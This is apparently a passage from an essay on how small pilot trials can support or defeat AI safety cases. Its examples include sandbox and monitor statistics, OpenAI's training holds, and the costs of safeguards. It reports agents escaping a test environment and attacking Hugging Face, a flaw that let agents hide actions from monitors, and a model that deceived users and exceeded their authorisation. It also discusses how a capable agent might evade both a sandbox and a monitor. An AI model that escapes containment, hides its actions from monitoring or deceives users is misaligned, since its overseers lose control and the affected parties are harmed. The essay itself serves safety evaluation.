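According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report whose title means "OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training", several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if fully carried out. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier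 AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that models needed a safety review before each new stage.

A pilot result can support one step of a safety argument. Suppose a company wants to show that AI agents won't reach the internet unnoticed during training. It argues that a *sandbox* (a sealed-off computing environment) will block nearly all attempts and that a monitor will catch the rest. In a pilot, the monitor catches 38 of 40 staged attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 1% to 17%. The company can claim that the monitor catches most attempts of the kinds it tested, but it should check whether the whole argument still holds if the monitor misses 17%.

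If the sandbox lets through 1 attempt in 100, the monitor misses 17% of attempts, and the two failures are independent, about 1 attempt in 600 succeeds unnoticed. But an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitor, in which case the rate could be close to 1 in 100. More staged attempts of the same kind wouldn't show whether the failures are independent, so the company would need to test the monitor on attempts that had already beaten the sandbox.

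A small trial can defeat a safety case more easily than it can support one. If the monitor misses 10 of 40 attempts, the confidence interval for its miss rate starts at 14%, so a safety case that depends on a rate of 5% fails. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra followed a similar logic. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more often exceeded what users had authorised. OpenAI could decide against release without knowing how much harm this would cause.

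OpenAI has also used smaller runs to decide about a larger one. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to assess their behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Smaller runs are a good way to test whether alerts reach the right people and whether staff can stop a run in time. They are weaker evidence about how the larger model will behave, because a result may not transfer to a more capable system.

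Permission can also come in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A small trial can justify a small release if the people in charge can notice harm quickly and undo it. It can't justify one when the harm could spread before anyone can react, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems.

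### When there is no time for a better trial

A developer facing an urgent risk may reasonably object that asking for better evidence means choosing no protection. Anthropic would have needed a much larger trial to show that the uplift from Opus 4 was below 2.8. Bringing the top of the interval down to 2.8 would have taken about 120 people in each group, if the ± figures are standard deviations and the estimate stayed at 2.53. Each person would have spent up to two days on a model that might soon be out of date. Quicker tests were also becoming less useful, because Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

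This is a convincing argument for adding a safeguard on weak evidence. The developer can also keep testing the safeguard after adding it, perhaps by switching it on for a random half of users first. That would leave the other half unprotected for a while, so this method suits a filter for rude replies better than one that blocks help with making biological weapons.

Urgency is a less convincing argument for a release, because the developer usually sets its own deadline. But waiting can also do harm. A new model might help security teams repair software before attackers find the faults, or customers might turn to a rival's less safe product in the meantime. A developer that relies on such reasons should estimate the benefit of releasing now rather than later, which is usually much smaller than the product's total benefit. In the example above, the benefit of 4 units was for the whole year.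 If a three-month delay would lose 1 unit of benefit and the extra time could settle whether the safeguard works, the delay isn't worthwhile for a release that gains 0.5 units at best. But the delay also avoids a possible loss of 2 units, and at a probability of 50% the developer shouldn't release yet in any case.

### A weak safeguard can make things worse

A safeguard that does nothing can still change how people behave. Engineers may give an agent more access because a monitor is watching it, or managers may stop funding a better monitor because the company already has a monitor. In the first example, the new safeguard has a net benefit of only 0.25 units. If its presence made people careless enough to raise the underlying harm by 7%, that benefit would disappear.

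A weak safeguard can also displace a better one. If the old safeguard were available for the unprotected product, the total cost would be 4.5 units with the old safeguard, 4.75 with the new one, and 5 with neither. The new safeguard is better than nothing, but it is the wrong choice if it stops the developer from buying the old one.

After its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. A trial in which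 a monitor caught 38 of 40 attempts would not have shown whether other actions could avoid reaching the monitor.

A new safeguard that might give false assurance is still worth using if the developer limits what it is allowed to justify. The developer can switch the monitor on and still give agents only the access they would have had without it. In a safety case, the developer can leave the monitor out of the calculation until a larger trial has shown how many attempts it catches. This takes some discipline, because the people who built the monitor will want credit for it.

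### Precaution has costs too

A safeguard often has certain and immediate drawbacks, even though it may turn out to have no benefit. A filter against biological weapons can block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that stricter security caused significant costs and delays. Some of those delays can affect safety. In August 2026, OpenAI said that many training and evaluation tasks were still paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, evidently because the pause was holding up that work too.

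One drawback of a rule that adds protection whenever a developer can't rule out danger is that a small trial leads to more protection than a large one, because it can rule out less. The protection may also never be removed. Anthropic had said it might reverse ASL-3 for Opus 4, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company said in its 2026 policy that it expects ASL-3 protections to continue across its models. This may well be right, since the later models are more capable, but it shows how a provisional measure can become permanent.

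Developers can deal with much of this by measuring side effects in the same small trial, since common side effects are far easier to detect than rare harm. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of ordinary questions, it will block about 10 of 200 in a test. If these wrongly blocked questions raise the new safeguard's cost from 1 unit to 1.3, its expected benefit of 1.25 no longer justifies adding it.

The developer should also decide in advance what would make it remove the safeguard. In the example with no other protection, the threshold is 40% for both adding and removing it. If a larger trial lowers the estimated chance that the safeguard works from 50% to 30%, the developer should remove it and spend the unit on something else.
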